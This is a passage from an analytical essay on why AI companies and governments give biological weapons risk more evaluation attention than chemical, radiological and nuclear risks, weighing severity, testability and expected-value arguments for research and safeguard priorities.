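Acting on such a possibility can be reasonable even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, a dangerous model would cause 200 extra expected deaths a year, and safeguards would prevent half of them. The safeguards would then prevent five expected deaths a year (0.05 × 200 × 0.5). The company has to weigh those five deaths against the burden on legitimate users, but it doesn't need to prove first that the model is dangerous.

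Anthropic's safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic has promised to keep these protections whatever its competitors do. OpenAI, by contrast, may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model with weaker ones, though it promises to stay more protective than that developer. OpenAI's safeguards could therefore weaken as competition grows.

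The safeguards of 2025 are weak evidence that AI is more dangerous in biology than in other fields, because companies had biological thresholds and tests that could trigger a precaution but did not always have equivalents for other fields. OpenAI, for example, no longer had a radiological threshold.

### What governments test

Governments also use broad categories but set narrower priorities within them. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI grouped all four CBRN fields together but asked officials to focus on biological weapons. It also required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, and no other weapons field had its own threshold.

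President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. That June, the Commerce Department told its AI testing centre to focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A White House plan the following month widened the list to all CBRN weapons and explosives. The Energy Department runs the nuclear testing of Anthropic's models separately.

The UK's AI Security Institute has a team for chemical and biological risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is the broadest approach, requiring companies that sign it to assess all four CBRN fields. The companies do most of that testing themselves, so the code doesn't ensure that the evidence is equally good in each field.

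### The case for putting biology first

The main argument for prioritizing biology is that an epidemic could keep growing after an attack, with no fixed limit on the number of victims, whereas a chemical attack harms the people who come into contact with the poison. OpenAI cites this difference in severity as its reason for testing biological abilities before chemical ones.

The possible scale of an epidemic can outweigh its very low probability. Known CBRN attacks by non-state groups have killed about 16 people a year. An epidemic that killed a million people would match that average in expected deaths if its chance of happening each year were one in 62,500. If the chance is higher, expected deaths give more reason to worry about the epidemic than about a repeat of the recorded attacks.

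The other arguments concern access. Living organisms reproduce, so a biological weapons project does not need a large supply of raw material, and much laboratory equipment is ordinary and fairly cheap. Nuclear and chemical projects depend more on controlled materials. Scientists also share biological knowledge and data widely, which gives AI more to learn from.

Biological weapons are hard to make even when the materials are cheap. Well-funded groups have failed at handling living organisms and scaling up production. An epidemic could also kill the attackers' own supporters, which may be why so few groups have tried to start one. Both problems lower the estimated probability of an attack, but they would have to lower it a great deal to offset the difference in scale.

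Scale is a strong reason to give biology more attention than chemical or radiological weapons, but a much weaker one for putting it ahead of nuclear weapons, because a nuclear war could also kill millions. The usual reply is that AI companies can do more about biology, since a chatbot cannot supply fissile material. That is a good reason for companies to put biology first, but not for governments, because AI could affect a nuclear crisis without helping anyone build a weapon.

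### The case that attention is skewed

Bajema and Zarka argue in their Vienna study that concern about biology draws attention away from chemical and nuclear risks. In the TIME article *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) say that AI safety work concentrates on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states, terrorist groups and other weapons.

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a box of test tubes to a White House briefing. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if someone assembled them properly, and Casagrande said that a chatbot had provided the instructions. The demonstration was memorable, but it was weak evidence about what a beginner could do, because Casagrande was an expert who could tell good advice from bad.

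Hersman and Nelson say that making a chemical weapon involves different technical steps from making a virus, so a test of one reveals little about the other. They also think that someone who explores a chemical attack today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow". Warning systems designed only for pandemics could miss that person. History gives this some support, since several groups, including Aum Shinrikyo, have moved between types of weapon.

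The article and the Vienna study are not fully independent, because Hersman used to direct the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which paid for the study. But Nelson specialises in biosecurity, so she has no obvious professional interest in moving attention away from biology.

The complaint about lone actors was more accurate in February 2026, when the article appeared, than it is now. Anthropic has a threshold for well-funded teams and has asked chemistry experts to test a model, and Meta considers states as well as non-state groups. But the complaint still applies to the largest trials, which recruited people with little or no expertise. No published trial measures how much AI would help a state weapons laboratory.

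Companies have some excuse for leaving out states. A government can hire experts and train its own model, so a company's safeguards may do little to stop it. Someone still has to examine the risk, but Hersman and Nelson argue that companies lack the classified intelligence to do it alone, while governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. They propose partnerships in which people with security clearances would work with both. Such a partnership could study state programmes and smaller attacks, but outsiders would have to take most of its conclusions on trust.

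### Does attention follow the easiest tests?

The focus on biology may come partly from convenience, because harmless stand-ins make biology the easiest field to test, while secrecy makes nuclear weapons the hardest. Both sides assume that people chose this focus because of what they believed about the danger.

Studying one field more than others can make it look more dangerous than it is. Nine of the ten earlier uplift studies that Gupta and colleagues list are wholly or mainly about biology. Suppose AI made no difference in any field and each study had a 5% chance of finding an effect by chance. The probability of at least one false positive would be 37% across nine studies, compared with 5% for a single study. If each false positive then led to funding for more studies in the same field, the imbalance would grow.

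The explanations predict different patterns of attention:

| If attention follows... | The pattern should be... |
|---|---|
| Possible harm | Biological and nuclear weapons first, with contagious diseases ahead of toxins |
| A familiar scenario | Tests of lone beginners and viruses, even where other attackers or weapons have a longer record |
| Ease of testing | Most studies where harmless substitutes exist, and nuclear tests only by people with clearance |

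Researchers can write chemical knowledge tests and grade chemical plans about as easily as biological ones, yet they have done much less of both. Possible harm explains that gap better than ease of testing, which does not explain it at all, and it is the reason OpenAI gives. Possible harm also explains why most tasks in the large laboratory trial resembled steps in building a virus, although about half of the biological events in Binder's data involved toxins.

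OpenAI has no nuclear threshold, partly because of secrecy, and the best-known tests of models' knowledge of nuclear weapons come from a government agency with the necessary clearance. If possible harm alone determined companies' priorities, they would give nuclear weapons about as much attention as biological ones. The difference fits the explanation that companies pay more attention to risks they can test easily. It could also reflect a sensible division of labour with government, but then more companies would probably describe what the government tests for them.

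The evidence that a familiar scenario drives the attention to biology is harder to interpret. Researchers may test beginners because they are picturing a lone terrorist, or because students are easier to recruit than weapons scientists. The lack of radiological thresholds fits the familiar-scenario explanation a little better, since a written radiological exercise is no harder to run than a chemical one. But radiological weapons would kill far fewer people than a pandemic, so the lower possible harm could also explain why they have no thresholds.

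On balance, the record suggests that biology gets more attention than chemical and radiological weapons mainly because of the harm a pandemic could do, which is a good reason to give it priority. Biology seems to get more attention than nuclear weapons largely because companies can test for biological risks. That explains where the evidence comes from, but it is no reason to think the nuclear risk is smaller.

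### Acting before the evidence is equal

Governments and companies can't wait for equally good evidence in every field, and the nuclear field may never have it. They can still make reasonable choices without a reliable ranking of the risks.

Developers could extend safeguards to fields where they would inconvenience few legitimate users. Filters for biology inconvenience many scientists, who ask about pathogens for good reasons. Far fewer people have a legitimate need for help with designing a radiological weapon, so blocking that help inconveniences few people even if the risk is small. Precaution should therefore depend on how much harm it prevents relative to the inconvenience it causes, and a low-ranked risk can still deserve a safeguard. Amazon strengthened its radiological filters after a single trial.

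Precautionary safeguards can become permanent. No test can prove that a model is harmless, so a company that applies safeguards whenever it cannot rule out danger may never find a reason to loosen them. The company would reduce this problem by setting a review date and stating in advance what evidence would justify looser safeguards.

Another option is to spend research money where uncertainty is greatest, provided that the findings could change a decision. Suppose a government can fund protection against either biological or chemical attacks. Biological protection would save 100 lives. Chemical protection has a 70% chance of saving 40 lives and a 30% chance of saving 200, depending on how much AI helps chemical attackers, so it would save 88 on average. Without more evidence, the government should fund biological protection.

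If the government could first learn from a study how much AI helps chemical attackers, it would choose chemical protection when that would save 200 lives, and biology otherwise. The expected number of lives saved would be 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200, or 130, which is 30 more than without the study. But if chemical protection could never save more than 90 lives, the government would choose biology whatever the study found, and the study would have no value for this decision.

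This reasoning favours research on chemical uplift and on AI in nuclear crises over another small trial of whether beginners can answer biology questions. Those two areas have few results, and a surprising one could change policy.

The broadest plan for such research is *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026), which RAND published in April. It draws on five workshops that brought together specialists in AI safety and in deterring CBRN attacks. It calls for research on how AI interacts with these weapons, and for better ways to assess risks, manage crises and deter attacks. It emphasizes competition between the United States and China.

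The agenda's most useful additions are crisis management and deterrence, because company thresholds cover help with making weapons but not decisions to use them. The agenda also includes state and non-state actors, and how AI could improve detection and defence. It identifies questions without answering them, and its focus on US defence policy may leave out questions that matter more to other countries.

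A government can also choose measures that help in several fields, so that ranking the risks wrongly does less damage. Hospitals that can treat many patients at once would be useful after a chemical, biological or radiological attack. Protecting AI models from theft guards against every kind of misuse. Companies could watch for users who move from one weapon to another, as past plotters have done, instead of monitoring each field separately.

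Other measures help in only one field but are worthwhile even if AI adds little risk. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a programme, announced in May 2026, that helps trusted developers build tools for biodefence and pandemic preparedness. Better preparation for pandemics would also save lives in a natural outbreak. Reliable communication between nuclear-armed rivals could also prevent a war that had nothing to do with AI. General measures will sometimes achieve less than well-targeted ones, so they are most attractive when the ranking is very uncertain.

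### Predictions that could turn out wrong

Governments can also learn more from future events if experts say beforehand what they expect. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, an October 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an AI-enabled terrorist attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack might happen.

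Predictions like these make it harder for people to claim after an attack that they had expected it to happen that way. But most of the predictions are about how an attack would happen, so nobody can score them until one does. They also cover only cyber, biological and chemical terrorism, not nuclear or radiological weapons or the actions of states.

A single attack would be weak evidence about whether AI helps chemical or biological attackers more. Of the 476 chemical and biological plots in the counts that Gupta and colleagues use, 81% were chemical. If AI increased successful attacks equally in both fields, and plots in each were otherwise equally likely to succeed, the first AI-enabled attack would have about an 81% chance of being chemical. If AI helped biological attackers three times as much, the chance would still be 59%. A chemical attack would therefore be only about 1.4 times as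 likely if AI helped both equally as if it helped biological attackers three times as much.
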